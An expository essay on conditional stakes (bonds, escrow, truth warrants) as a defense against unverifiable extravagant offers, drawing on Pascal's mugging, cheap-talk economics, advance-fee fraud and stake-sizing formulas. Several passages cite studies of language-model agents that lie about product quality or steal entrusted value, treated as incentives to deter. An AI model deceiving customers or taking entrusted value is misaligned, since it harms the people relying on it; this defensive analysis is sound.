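# Conditional stakes as a defense against extravagant offers that cannot be checked

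## Offers that cost nothing to make

A conditional stake is something of value that a person loses if a claim he has made proves false, and keeps or recovers if it proves true. Examples are a builder's performance bond and the money each side puts up in a bet. Conditional stakes are a defense against extravagant offers, which are promises that a person who does not intend to keep them can make as large as he likes without losing anything. The claimant makes such an offer, and the target must decide whether to give something up because of it.

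*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), presents the standard example as a three-page dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun stops Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, in a dark alley and tries to talk him out of his wallet, which holds 10 livres. The mugger promises to bring back double the sum tomorrow, then ten times the sum, and Pascal declines both offers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal still declines, with good reason, because his credence falls as the promise grows. He might grant a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres, but he rates the chance of seeing 20,000 much lower, since he doubts that the mugger has that much money.

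The mugger's next move takes away that brake. He now professes to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension", with magical powers to hand out any finite amount of money or of utility. Pascal, as Bostrom draws him, measures utility in happy days, sets no upper bound on it, and makes no deduction for risk or delay. He gives the magical powers a probability of one in a quadrillion. To the powers together with the will to honor any promise, "however extravagantly generous", he gives one in 10 quadrillion. That second figure no longer depends on how much the mugger promises, and the rest is arithmetic. The 10 livres are worth one happy day, or 1 unit of utility. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would make the deal exactly fair, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion:

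10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ − 1 = 99

Pascal's expected surplus is nearly 100 units. He admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Pascal never asks for a deposit. By his own account, the mugger can produce any finite sum, so he could leave 20,000 livres with a neighbor overnight and collect them once the happy days had begun. When Pascal asks why he should believe any of this, the mugger answers, "Trust me!" Refusing to leave a deposit would not prove the mugger a liar, since he might say that his magic works only on the following day. But an Operator who can conjure any sum tomorrow and none tonight is stranger than one without that limit, and Pascal should find him less likely. Philosophers disagree about whether Pascal's credence should fall far enough to offset a promise that the mugger can multiply again.

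### Threats and offers

Bostrom took the name of the problem from *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each ^ is an arrow in a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is an exponential tower of that many threes. The threat uses one more arrow, which takes the stranger one keystroke to add. Yudkowsky worried about a machine that reasons by a formal version of Occam's razor, under which a hypothesis becomes less probable as its shortest description becomes longer. A slightly longer description can increase the number of victims far more than it lowers the probability.

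The difference between an offer and a threat matters to anyone who wants to demand a stake. An offer is tested after the target has paid, when the date arrives and the claimant either delivers or does not. A threat is tested only if the target refuses, because once the target pays, the threatener has nothing left to do and nobody learns whether he could or would have carried it out.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob stays, Alice must either waste $100 or back down. Suppose that Bob suspects a bluff and insists that she put up $200, which she forfeits if he stays and she doesn't run the advertisements. Backing down would now cost her $200 and the advertisements only $100,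 so she will run them. Bob's demand has made a possible bluff credible, which leaves him worse off. When a claimant makes an offer instead of a threat, the same demand gives the claimant a stronger reason to deliver something the target wants.

One part of a threat works like an offer: the promise to do no harm once the target has paid. Alice could put up money that she forfeits if the advertisements run after Bob has left. This doesn't help against Yudkowsky's stranger, because nobody inside our world could observe whether the simulated people had lived. Threats need other defenses, and Oesterheld and colleagues tested one on agents built from language models. Bob has his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which doesn't harm Bob if she does it.

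### Cheap talk

The mugger's promises are what economists call cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Whether the message is true or false, the sender gains or loses only through what the listener does next.

Such talk can still be informative, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when with the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, while Rayco initially considers the two equally likely. Rayco has a demanding job that suits high ability and an undemanding one that suits low ability. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays enough more that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will say her ability is high either way, and Rayco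 will learn nothing from her claim.

In this second case, Rayco gains 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job, 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If an applicant is equally likely to be able or less able, Rayco does best by giving everyone the undemanding job. The able Sally, who told the truth, then gets 0 instead of 2. Honest claimants therefore have their own reason to want a way to back their claims, and a demand for a stake need not offend them.

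Most real cases lie between full agreement and full conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in these cases the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and that talk can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), an MIT lecture, works through a simple version in which the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the sender wants the listener to act as if it were higher by a fixed amount b. If the sender's message distinguishes two ranges, Wolitzky's conditions put the boundary between them at 1/2 − 2b. When b is 0.1, the sender can credibly say whether the number is above or below 0.3, but can't be more precise. When b reaches 0.25, the boundary reaches 0 and no message conveys anything.

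Pascal's mugger wants the wallet whether or not he has magical powers, so his claim to have them tells Pascal nothing. Wolitzky gives this as a standard case of uninformative talk, in which the sender always wants the listener to say yes. Talk can be informative when the sender wants a yes but is indifferent about some detail. For example, a seller with two goods who doesn't care which one he sells can credibly tell a buyer which is better. In Wolitzky's example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The exception doesn't help the mugger, because he cares whether Pascal believes in the magic.

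A more serious objection is that people lie less than these models predict. Farrell and Rabin concede this and cite bargaining experiments as evidence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post likewise observed that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Pascal is therefore right to give the mugger a little credence. Someone who makes an extravagant offer exploits this ordinary trust by multiplying it by a number they choose.

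A claimant who intends to keep a promise must deliver twice as much if he doubles it, while a liar can promise any amount because he never has to deliver it. The size of a promise is therefore no sign of sincerity, and may well be a sign of the opposite. Another commenter under the same post suggested that even a stranger who really could destroy vast populations, out of everyone's sight, would do better to exaggerate that power by an order of magnitude or two and ask for $6, or $10. A target who gives in to large numbers also encourages everyone else to try the same tactic on him. Yudkowsky wondered whether his own reluctance to pay came from an instinct to resist arguments "anyone could make". The theory of cheap talk supports that instinct, because if honest and dishonest claimants would say the same words, hearing those words doesn't help a listener tell which kind of claimant is speaking.

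*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a scale with cheap talk at one end and, at the other, situations in which listeners can verify what they hear, so a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. A conditional stake moves a claim part of the way from cheap talk toward the other end. A false statement is still just as easy to make, but the speaker now risks losing the stake by making it.

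### The everyday form: advance-fee fraud

Most people will encounter Pascal's mugging as advance-fee fraud, in a letter or text message. The victim pays money expecting something more valuable and receives far less than that, or nothing. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 7,762 complaints of advance-fee fraud, with losses of $155.9 million, and another 5,623 complaints, with losses of $194.1 million, under lotteries, sweepstakes and inheritances. These figures exclude fraud that victims didn't report. They also leave out much of the fraud that works this way, because the FBI files each complaint under a single heading and counts investment scams separately, even those that end with a demand for "taxes and fees" before the victim can withdraw any money.

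Advance-fee frauds promise a large reward for a small payment, as the mugger does in Bostrom's dialogue. The Police Service of Northern Ireland's *Advance Fee Fraud* gives the example of a £30,000 prize that the winner can claim for a release fee of £10. By the mugger's reasoning, anyone who thinks the letter has better than 1 chance in 3,000 of being genuine should pay. The same page warns of clairvoyants who promise happiness for a small fee, which is very nearly the plot of the dialogue. *Be on the Lookout for Advance Fee Fraud*, an investor alert from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes a scheme in which two purported psychics allegedly took more than $180 million from more than a million Americans. Each letter claimed to report a personal vision of the recipient's coming wealth, but the letters were identical, and tens of thousands went out every month.

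The fee seldom stays small. The FBI's figures work out to an average loss of about $20,000 per complaint for advance-fee fraud and $34,500 for lotteries and inheritances. According to *Lottery scams*, guidance from Report Fraud, the British police's fraud-reporting service, the fraudsters give a new reason after each payment why the winnings cannot be released without another. The SEC's *Advance Fee Fraud* notes that when the bait is an investment account with fictitious profits, victims often pay more to unlock the account than they put into it.

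One way to test such an offer is to ask the claimant to deduct the fee from the payout and send the rest, as the sweepstakes company Sweeppea recommends in *Did I Win?*. A genuine payer loses nothing by deducting a £10 fee from a £30,000 prize and sending £29,990, but a fraudster has no prize to deduct it from. According to Report Fraud's guidance, fraudsters come prepared with reasons why the fees "can't be taken out of your winnings", so the test works only if the target treats every such reason as a failure. The cryptocurrency exchange CoinJar applies the same idea to withdrawals in *Asked to Pay a Fee to Withdraw Your Own Money?* (2026), explaining that a real fee is deducted from the customer's balance, while a fake one requires a separate payment.

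Pascal could have tried this defense. The mugger says he wants the wallet for foreign trade, because livres are valuable in the Seventh Dimension, but a being who can create any finite sum of money could take his 10 livres out of the money he creates.

The test works only if the payout already exists, as a lottery prize or an account balance should. An inventor who promises to triple an investor's money in two years may be honest, but he has no payout yet to deduct anything from. The investor can ask him to put up a stake instead.

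It matters who puts up the stake. The SEC warns of fraudsters who offer to buy a victim's worthless shares, provided that the victim first pays a "security deposit" or posts a "performance bond". Others have the victim send the fee to an escrow agent or a lawyer, which makes the scheme look legitimate. These terms suggest a conditional stake, but the money at risk is the victim's, and a fraudster can call a payment a bond as easily as he can make any other claim.

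### The parts of a conditional stake

A conditional stake has six parts: a claim, a deadline, an asset at risk, a holder, a judge, and a rule for cases that nobody can decide. The mugger's early offer to bring 20,000 livres to Pascal's house the next day is ordinary enough to illustrate all six.

| Part | How Pascal might fill it in | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The mugger will bring 20,000 livres to Pascal's house | The mugger reinterprets his promise afterwards |
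| Deadline | Noon tomorrow | The money is always about to arrive |
| Asset at risk | A gold ring that belongs to the mugger | A false promise still costs nothing |
| Holder | A notary whom both men accept | The mugger keeps the ring and disappears with it |
| Judge | The same notary, who waits at the house and counts the coins | Each man declares himself right |
| Rule for undecided cases | The ring goes back if the notary falls ill and nobody else can say what happened | The two men quarrel over the ring, or the notary keeps it |

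Several of these entries are harder to fill in than they look. The asset has to be something the mugger would mind losing, and its required value depends on what he hopes to gain and how reliably the judge catches lies. The claim also has to be checkable by the deadline. A promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days would take about 2.7 quadrillion years to keep, so no notary could confirm that the mugger had kept all of it. Pascal would have to stake the ring on a part of the promise that somebody can check by noon, such as the arrival of a sum of money, and success would show only that the mugger could deliver that part.

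The rule for undecided cases affects how both parties behave. If the ring goes back to the mugger whenever the notary cannot decide, the mugger benefits from confusion and may try to cause it. If the ring goes to Pascal, he has a reason to bolt his door at noon and say that nobody came. The parties have to agree on the rule before either of them knows which version would favor him.

Different mechanisms assign these parts to different people. In a bond, the claimant deposits the asset in advance and forfeits it on failure. In escrow, a third party or a program holds assets, often the target's payment, until a stated condition is met. An insurer or other guarantor examines a claimant and then puts its own money behind the claim. In a bet, both sides risk money on the same question. Costly signals are a related device, but they require even an honest claimant to pay, and the claimant does not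 get the money back.

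## How large a stake must be

The gold ring that the mugger leaves with the notary protects Pascal only if the mugger would lose enough by forfeiting it. We can find how much is enough by comparing what a liar and an honest claimant would each expect to gain by posting a stake. The comparison uses six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | What the target gives up and the claimant receives |
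| B | The stake |
| c | What it costs an honest claimant to deliver |
| q | The detection rate: the probability that a false claim leads to loss of the stake |
| e | The wrongful forfeiture rate: the probability that a true claim leads to loss of the stake |
| k | The cost of locking up one unit of capital until the judge decides |

Assume for now that claimants are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain, and that losing the stake costs them its full value.

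A liar takes w and delivers nothing. He loses the stake with probability q. He also has to do without the money while the holder keeps it, which costs him kB even if nobody catches him. On average he gains

w − (q + k)B

An honest claimant takes the same w and spends c on delivery. He does without the money too, but he loses it only if the judge makes a mistake, so he gains

w − c − (e + k)B

Lying stops paying when the liar's gain falls to zero, which happens when

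B ≥ w/(q + k)

The target may want to break even on false claims as well as discourage them. If the forfeited stake goes to him, he recovers qB on average from each false claim, and this covers his payment when

B ≥ w/q

This stake is slightly larger than deterrence requires, because the liar also bears a cost of capital that the target doesn't receive. The larger stake also protects the target from people who sincerely believe a false claim. A mugger who wrongly believes he comes from the Seventh Dimension expects to get his ring back, so the risk of losing it won't deter him, and his stake shows only that he is confident.

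Honest claimants will take part only if they don't expect to lose by it, which limits the stake from above:

B ≤ (w − c)/(e + k)

A single stake can deter liars and remain acceptable to honest claimants only if w/(q + k) is no larger than (w − c)/(e + k). Multiplying out and rearranging gives

q − e ≥ (c/w)(q + k)

The left side measures how well the judge can tell false claims from true ones. The right side grows with the share of the payment that an honest claimant spends on delivery. When the condition holds by some margin, the target can choose a stake that honest claimants will post and liars won't. Economists call this separation, and it makes posting the stake informative, unlike the mugger's words. If q equals e and delivery costs anything, no stake can separate the two groups.

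Some claimants could deliver but would rather avoid the cost of doing so. Once they have posted the stake, they deliver if (q − e)B is at least c. This adds no new requirement, because the condition for separation is equivalent to c/(q − e) ≤ w/(q + k). Any stake that deters people who can't deliver is therefore also large enough to make those who can deliver do so.

A liar who could earn little honestly is harder to deter than one who could earn more, as the payoffs in a simulated market show. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), sellers built on language models can attach an $8 stake to a claim about a product's quality. A seller earns $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. If buyers challenge the false claim with probability p, the lie earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is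 less than $4 once p exceeds 1/4. But a seller who could make only low-quality products would earn just $1 honestly, so lying would remain more profitable until p reached 5/8.

The stake w/q corresponds to a rule for fines that Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. If an offense does harm h and the authorities catch the offender with probability p, the fine should be h/p, so that the expected fine equals the harm. By the same reasoning, a money-back guarantee is too weak, because a liar who risks only having to return what he took still gains whenever he escapes. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, likewise argue that courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the harm only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

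### Why the size of the promise drops out

None of these conditions depends on the size of the promised reward. If Pascal's notary catches four lies in five, a ring worth 12.5 livres protects a wallet of 10 livres. The same ring is enough whether the mugger promises 20 livres or 20,000, provided the notary can judge both promises equally well.

If the stake is at least w/q and goes to Pascal on forfeiture, he can also accept the exchange without estimating how likely the promise is to be true. He receives more than he paid if it is true, and forfeited stakes cover his payment on average if it is false. The mugger therefore gains nothing by multiplying the reward to make up for a low credence.

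The stake must be judged against everything the claimant collects by showing it. A fraudster who shows one deposit of 12.5 to a hundred victims, and takes 10 from each, has risked 12.5 to gain 1,000. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) avoids this problem by making the stake a fraction of the value that customers entrust to an AI agent. In the paper's baseline, an agent with the best possible reputation can steal 70% of that value or earn a 6% fee by honest work, and returning under a new identity costs it 5%. If misconduct always costs the agent its stake and locking up capital is free, theft beats honest work in the current period unless the stake exceeds 70 − 6 − 5 = 59% of the value entrusted. This threshold doesn't depend on what the agent promises about its services. Future business would give the agent a further reason to behave.

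Making the stake equal to the difference in value between what the seller promised and what he delivered is reasonable for ordinary goods, but it fails for extravagant offers. Lei and colleagues chose a stake of $8 on this basis, because a high-quality product is worth $12 to the buyer and a low-quality one $4. A deceived buyer, who paid $8 for something worth $4, is only $4 worse off than if he had bought nothing. The same rule would require the mugger to deposit 1,000 quadrillion happy days, although Pascal needs protection only for his wallet, which is also all that a lying mugger can gain.

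The size of the promise can still matter indirectly. A larger promise may take longer to fulfill, which raises k, or be harder to check, which lowers q. It also costs more to keep. Once c exceeds w, an honest claimant loses on the exchange even without a stake, so he needs some other reason to make the offer. A genuine lottery has such a reason, since it owes the winner £30,000 whether or not he pays a £10 fee. A stranger who offers £30,000 for £10 but owes nobody anything should be able to explain what he gains.

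### An accurate judge and a poor one

Suppose the target gives up 10, delivery costs an honest claimant 2, and locking up one unit of capital costs 0.01. The table compares a judge who catches 80% of false claims and wrongly punishes 2% of true ones with a judge who catches 5% and wrongly punishes 4%.

| | q = 0.8, e = 0.02 | q = 0.05, e = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest stake that deters liars | 10/0.81 ≈ 12.3 | 10/0.06 ≈ 167 |
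| Smallest stake that compensates the target | 10/0.8 = 12.5 | 10/0.05 = 200 |
| Largest stake that honest claimants accept | 8/0.03 ≈ 267 | 8/0.05 = 160 |

With the accurate judge, any stake from 12.5 to about 267 works. At a stake of 20, a liar expects to lose 6.2 and an honest claimant expects to gain 7.4. At a stake of 10, equal to what the target pays, a liar still expects to gain 1.9.

With the poor judge, no stake deters liars without also deterring honest claimants. Honest claimants drop out above 160, while liars keep posting until the stake reaches 167. Between those amounts only liars post, so a target who takes the stake as a sign of honesty will trust liars.

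The poor judge fails mainly because he punishes too many honest claimants. If he still caught only 5% of lies but cut wrongful forfeitures from 4% to 1%, honest claimants would accept stakes up to 8/0.02 = 400, and any stake from 200 to 400 would work. A judge who catches few lies can therefore be useful, as long as he seldom takes an honest claimant's stake.

The target has to guess q, and some liars are harder to catch than others. Suppose the accurate judge catches half of the liars 95% of the time and the other half 65% of the time, which still averages 80%. A stake of 12.5 deters the clumsy liars, but the skilled ones still gain on average, so only they turn up. The target recovers an average of about 8.1 of the 10 he paid each of them. To deter them too, he should have divided 10 by 0.65 and asked for a stake of 15.4. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds a related problem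 in the law: when penalties depend on average probabilities, dividing the harm by the chance of punishment generally doesn't produce the best deterrence.

A target who is unsure how often the judge catches lies can ask for a larger stake. A stake of 25 compensates him as long as the judge catches at least 40% of lies. An honest claimant loses only 0.75 on average, because this judge rarely errs against honest claimants.

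### Why not demand an enormous stake

If larger stakes cost so little, the target might demand a very large one from every claimant and check only a few claims. Gary Becker made a similar argument about crime in 1968. As Polinsky and Shavell explain it, a government that raises the fine and lowers the probability of detection in proportion deters offenders just as well and spends less on the police. They add that this holds for people who are indifferent to risk, and that the best fine may be well below the maximum when people dislike risk.

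Employers don't behave as this argument suggests. A firm could ask its workers to post bonds that they would forfeit if it caught them cheating. Since monitoring costs money and demanding a larger bond does not, the firm should demand very large bonds and spend nothing on monitoring. Dickens, Katz and Lang (1986) make this argument and conclude that something must limit the bonds, because real firms spend a great deal on monitoring. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) judged that the most plausible explanations were legal restrictions on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) examines moral hazard, shortage of ready money and legal restrictions as limits on bonds against environmental damage. A target who relies on a court to enforce the forfeiture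 should therefore find out whether it would enforce a stake many times larger than his payment.

The cost of capital is another limit in the formulas. Suppose the accurate judge checks only one claim in a hundred, chosen at random, so that q falls to 0.008 and e to 0.0002. Deterring liars now takes a stake of about 556 and compensating the target takes 1,250, but honest claimants will post no more than about 784. Checking fewer claims reduces both wrongful and justified forfeitures, but not the cost of locking up the money.

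A longer wait has a similar effect. If capital costs 6% a year, a k of 0.01 corresponds to a wait of two months. For a promise due in ten years, k is about 0.6 even without compounding, and the accurate judge's range shrinks from 12.5–267 to 12.5–12.9. Gatta and colleagues describe a similar danger for AI agents, "over-staking", in which the required stake is so high that the cost of locking up capital uses up the fee for honest work.

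Risk aversion lowers the practical maximum further. With the accurate judge, an honest claimant who posts 260 gains 0.2 on average but has a 1-in-50 chance of losing 260. Few people would take that bet to earn 8. Risk aversion also discourages liars, so a cautious population needs smaller stakes than the formulas suggest. Polinsky and Shavell note that when people are risk-averse, judicial mistakes of either kind generally lower the best penalty. A target who doesn't know how his claimants feel about risk would do well to set the stake near the bottom of the range, with some margin for error in q.

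### Who should receive a forfeited stake

A liar loses the same amount whether his stake goes to the target, goes to a charity or is destroyed. The choice of recipient still affects deterrence because it changes who has a reason to complain.

Paying the stake to the target compensates him and gives him a reason to report lies. In the market that Lei and colleagues simulated, a challenge costs the buyer $1 and wins him the seller's $8 if it succeeds, so it's worth challenging whenever he thinks the chance of a false label is above 1/8. The simulated verification never errs, so a buyer can't profit by complaining about an honest seller. Real judges make mistakes, so a target who stands to receive the stake can make a false complaint and hope the judge wrongly upholds it.

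Suppose that a complaint costs the target 1, and that the judge upholds 80% of complaints about false claims and 2% of complaints about true ones. A cheated target will complain if the award is more than 1.25. A target who got what he was promised will complain only if it is more than 50. An award of 13.75 repays a cheated target, on average, for both the 10 he gave up and the cost of complaining, and it leaves a false complaint unprofitable. If the stake is 60 and the target would receive all of it, he gains on average by complaining about every claimant, even the honest ones. He should receive 13.75, and the other 46.25 should go elsewhere.

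A less accurate judge makes this compromise impossible. If he upholds 5% of justified complaints and 4% of unjustified ones, false complaints become profitable once the award exceeds 25, but compensating the target takes an award of 220. An award large enough to compensate victims therefore also encourages false complaints. Honest claimants then face more complaints, so e rises and the largest stake they will accept falls.

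In *Decoupling Liability*, Polinsky and Che (1991) made the general case for separating what a wrongdoer pays from what the victim receives. If the two amounts start out equal, a lawmaker can raise the payment and lower the award so that potential wrongdoers remain exactly as careful as before. Victims then sue less often, which saves legal costs. Some American states already separated the two amounts for punitive damages at the time, giving plaintiffs 67% in Colorado, 40% in Florida and, in certain cases, 25% in Iowa, with the rest going to public funds. For very serious harms, Polinsky and Che would let the award exceed the payment, with the government adding the difference, but they warn that people might then invent accidents to collect the subsidy.

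Their argument depends on how hard each side fights. *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico 2002) reaches a different conclusion after accounting for how the sums at stake affect what the parties spend on a lawsuit. With a forfeited stake, a claimant who could lose 60 will hire a better lawyer than a target who could win 13.75, and the judge may catch fewer lies as a result.

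If the holder gives the whole stake to a third party or destroys it, the target has no financial reason to complain, whether falsely or truthfully. With a complaint fee of 1 and no award, q could fall close to zero, and the stake would then deter nobody. This arrangement suits claims that a judge checks routinely, without waiting for a complaint. It leaves the target unprotected against sincere mistakes, since the stake does not repay him. A third party who receives the stake gains from forfeiture, so neither the holder nor the judge should receive it.

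### Claimants who have too little to lose

So far, a stake of B has been worth exactly B to both the claimant and the target, but its value to each can differ. Deterrence depends on what the stake is worth to the claimant, and compensation depends on what it is worth to the target. A mugger who really could conjure any sum of money wouldn't mind forfeiting some, so a deposit of livres would give him no reason to deliver the happy days, though it would still repay Pascal, who can't conjure money. The mugger might dread losing a family heirloom, though Pascal could sell it for very little. Stolen or borrowed money may satisfy the target while giving the claimant little reason to be honest.

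The type of asset also affects k. Gatta and colleagues observe that locking up stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money, can be expensive because the owner could otherwise lend them out. An asset with few other uses is cheaper to lock up, but its owner may not mind losing it much. Paying interest on the stake while the holder keeps it lowers k without this drawback.

A claimant's wealth sets a firmer limit on the stake. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and firms that cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. They take too many risks and too little care. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, since it would bear only a small part of them.

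A good reason to collect the stake in advance is that a penniless mugger can promise to pay a million livres if he breaks his word as easily as he can promise the reward. The promised penalty therefore adds no credibility to his offer, whereas a ring already held by the notary proves that he has something to lose.

When a claimant can't post a large enough stake, the target can pay less. With the accurate judge, the target can safely pay 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 to a claimant who can deposit only 8. The target might also split a payment of 10 into two payments of 5 and make the second only after the judge has checked half of the work. A stake of 6.25 then covers each payment, because the claimant never holds more than 5 that he hasn't earned.

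These adjustments don't help an honest claimant who has nothing to deposit. He looks like a penniless liar, since neither can post the stake. A target can treat a sufficient stake as evidence of sincerity, but he shouldn't treat the lack of a stake as proof of fraud unless he knows the claimant could have afforded one.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, studied the same trade-off for activities such as driving and transporting hazardous waste. Requiring participants to own a certain amount keeps out people who would be careless because they have little to lose, but also some people whose activity would do more good than harm. The latter group may be unable to use the benefit from their activity to meet the requirement, either because it isn't money or because it arrives only afterwards. An honest inventor who needs an investor's money before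 he can earn any of his own faces the second problem.

Shavell proves that the best requirement is always below the full harm a participant could cause. If a regulator lowers the requirement slightly from that level, the people it newly admits still have almost enough at risk to behave well. Most of them should take part, and the gain from their participation outweighs the negligible damage done by the few who shouldn't. A marketplace that sets one stake for all its sellers faces a similar choice, and may reasonably accept some losses from fraud to admit honest sellers with little money. A target dealing with a single stranger has less reason to accept a lower stake, though he also loses any good offers he turns away.

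Better judging eases the problem because a smaller stake is then enough. With the accurate judge, a stake of 12.5 protects the target, and an honest claimant who has to borrow the stake still profits if the loan costs less than 62% of the amount borrowed. If the judge caught only 30% of lies, the stake would have to be 33.3, and the loan would have to cost less than 22%.

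## Bonds on individual claims

To bond a single claim, the claimant posts a stake with a holder. Anyone who doubts the claim can challenge it, a judge rules on the challenge, and the holder returns the stake or pays it out. Courts use a version of this procedure when one party's unproven claim would impose costs on another.

Suppose a company sues a rival for patent infringement and asks a US federal court to stop the rival's sales before the trial. If the court agrees and the patent claim later fails, the rival has wrongly lost months of sales. Under Rule 65(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the court may therefore issue such an order only if the company gives security, in an amount the court considers proper to cover the costs and damages of anyone wrongly restrained. Only the federal government is exempt.

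The amount of the security matters because the rival generally can't recover more than that. If the court requires only $100,000 and the order costs the rival $1 million, the rival bears most of the loss. Courts still sometimes accept a token sum, for example from a poor plaintiff or one who sues in the public interest. They face the same trade-off as a marketplace that lowers its required stake to admit honest sellers with little money.

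A court can refuse the order if the company won't provide security. Most claimants don't need anyone's permission to speak, so nobody can require a bond from them, but they can offer one.

### Truth warrants

A truth warrant is a bond that a claimant voluntarily attaches to one statement, and that others can win by showing the statement is false. *Free Speech, Platforms, and the Fake News Problem* (Van Alstyne, 2022) proposed truth warrants for political and commercial advertising. A manufacturer who advertises a product as "made in the USA" might deposit $10,000 for a limited period. Anyone who believes the product comes from elsewhere can pay a modest fee to cover the cost of a hearing, where a jury of randomly chosen peers decides. If the jury finds the claim false, the challenger receives the $10,000. If the jury finds it true, or if nobody challenges it in time, the manufacturer gets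 the deposit back.

Van Alstyne argues that fact-checking puts the burden on the wrong people. Platforms and readers usually know less about a claim than its author does, and inventing a lie takes less work than researching the truth. A warrant makes the author bear the risk. It also gives an insider, such as a worker who unpacks the product from foreign crates, a reason to speak up.

Van Alstyne's claim that an honest advertiser can give this guarantee at no cost holds only if the jury never errs and the advertiser had no other use for the money. Otherwise he needs something in return. In *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)*, Harper and Bambauer (2026) suggest that platforms could show guaranteed statements to more people, so an honest speaker would get his deposit back and also reach people he otherwise couldn't.

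Harper and Bambauer also describe a similar proposal by law professors Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert, who call the deposit a "truth bounty". Challengers might have a year to act and would pay a fee of a few percent of the bounty. The fee has to discourage frivolous challenges without blocking good ones, and the minimum fee depends on how often the judge or jury errs. If juries wrongly uphold 8% of challenges to true claims, a $10,000 bounty needs a fee above $800, unless the challenger receives only part of the forfeited money.

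Half-truths need a separate rule. Van Alstyne's example is an advertisement saying that Hunter Biden served on the board of a corrupt Ukrainian company while his father, as vice president, tried to get a Ukrainian prosecutor fired. Viewers will infer that Joe Biden was protecting the company, but Van Alstyne says Biden wanted the prosecutor removed for failing to pursue corruption. Van Alstyne would use the sliding scales that fact-checkers already apply, so the holder would return half the deposit for a claim that is half true. This is fairer than an all-or-nothing verdict, but it halves the penalty. If a half-truth persuades as many people as an outright lie, advertisers will switch to half-truths unless the deposit is twice as large.

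Van Alstyne would set the deposit to match the expected harm to society, like a charge for pollution. A politician could still lie, but would have to pay for the damage. That amount doesn't suit a target deciding whether to believe a claim, because it may be much smaller than what the advertiser gains by lying.

A single warrant also can't compensate everyone who relied on the claim, because the first successful challenger takes the whole deposit and the other buyers of the mislabeled product get nothing. Requiring a larger deposit for a larger audience would at least keep the penalty in line with what the liar can gain.

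### Experiments with news headlines

In *Truth Warrants*, Nichols (2025) tested whether people share and believe news differently when they can stake money on it. Nichols ran three experiments with 5,277 participants in total and preregistered the main analyses.

In the first experiment, 1,490 social media users started with a bonus of 50 cents and decided which of 20 headlines to share. Half the headlines were true. All participants gained 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and lost 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true, to imitate how social media reward attention. Some participants could also label a headline as true when they shared it, at no cost. Others could use the same label, but gained a further 10 cents if a headline they labeled was true and lost 10 cents if it was false.

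The third experiment, with 1,784 people, repeated the test with 16 headlines per person and added a group that was not paid for sharing. The table shows how many true headlines participants shared for every false one.

| Incentives | First experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | not tested | 1.31 |
| Payment for interesting headlines | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| The same payment, with a free label | 1.00 | not tested |
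| The same payment, with a staked label | 1.64 | 1.48 |

People risked nothing by using the free label, although it may have reminded them to think about accuracy. In the first experiment, it raised the sharing of true headlines by 10.5 percentage points and had no measurable effect on the sharing of false ones. Attaching 10 cents to the label raised the sharing of true headlines by another 13.8 points and cut the sharing of false ones by 8.9 points. People who had the staked label available also shared fewer false but interesting headlines unlabeled, 1.40 out of 5 instead of 1.95, though each would have earned them 5 cents.

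Participants in these experiments earned 10 cents for being right, whereas a real truth warrant only returns the claimant's own money. Someone who thinks a headline has probability p of being true expects to gain 10p − 10(1 − p) cents by labeling it, which is positive whenever p is above one half. The label therefore showed only that the sharer thought the headline more likely true than false. Some of the increase in sharing of true headlines may have come from the reward rather than the risk of loss.

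Nobody had to challenge or judge anything, either, because Nichols had classified the headlines beforehand. Every false label led to a loss and no true label did, so q was 1 and e was 0 in the formulas. Nichols leaves the choice of a real judge to future work.

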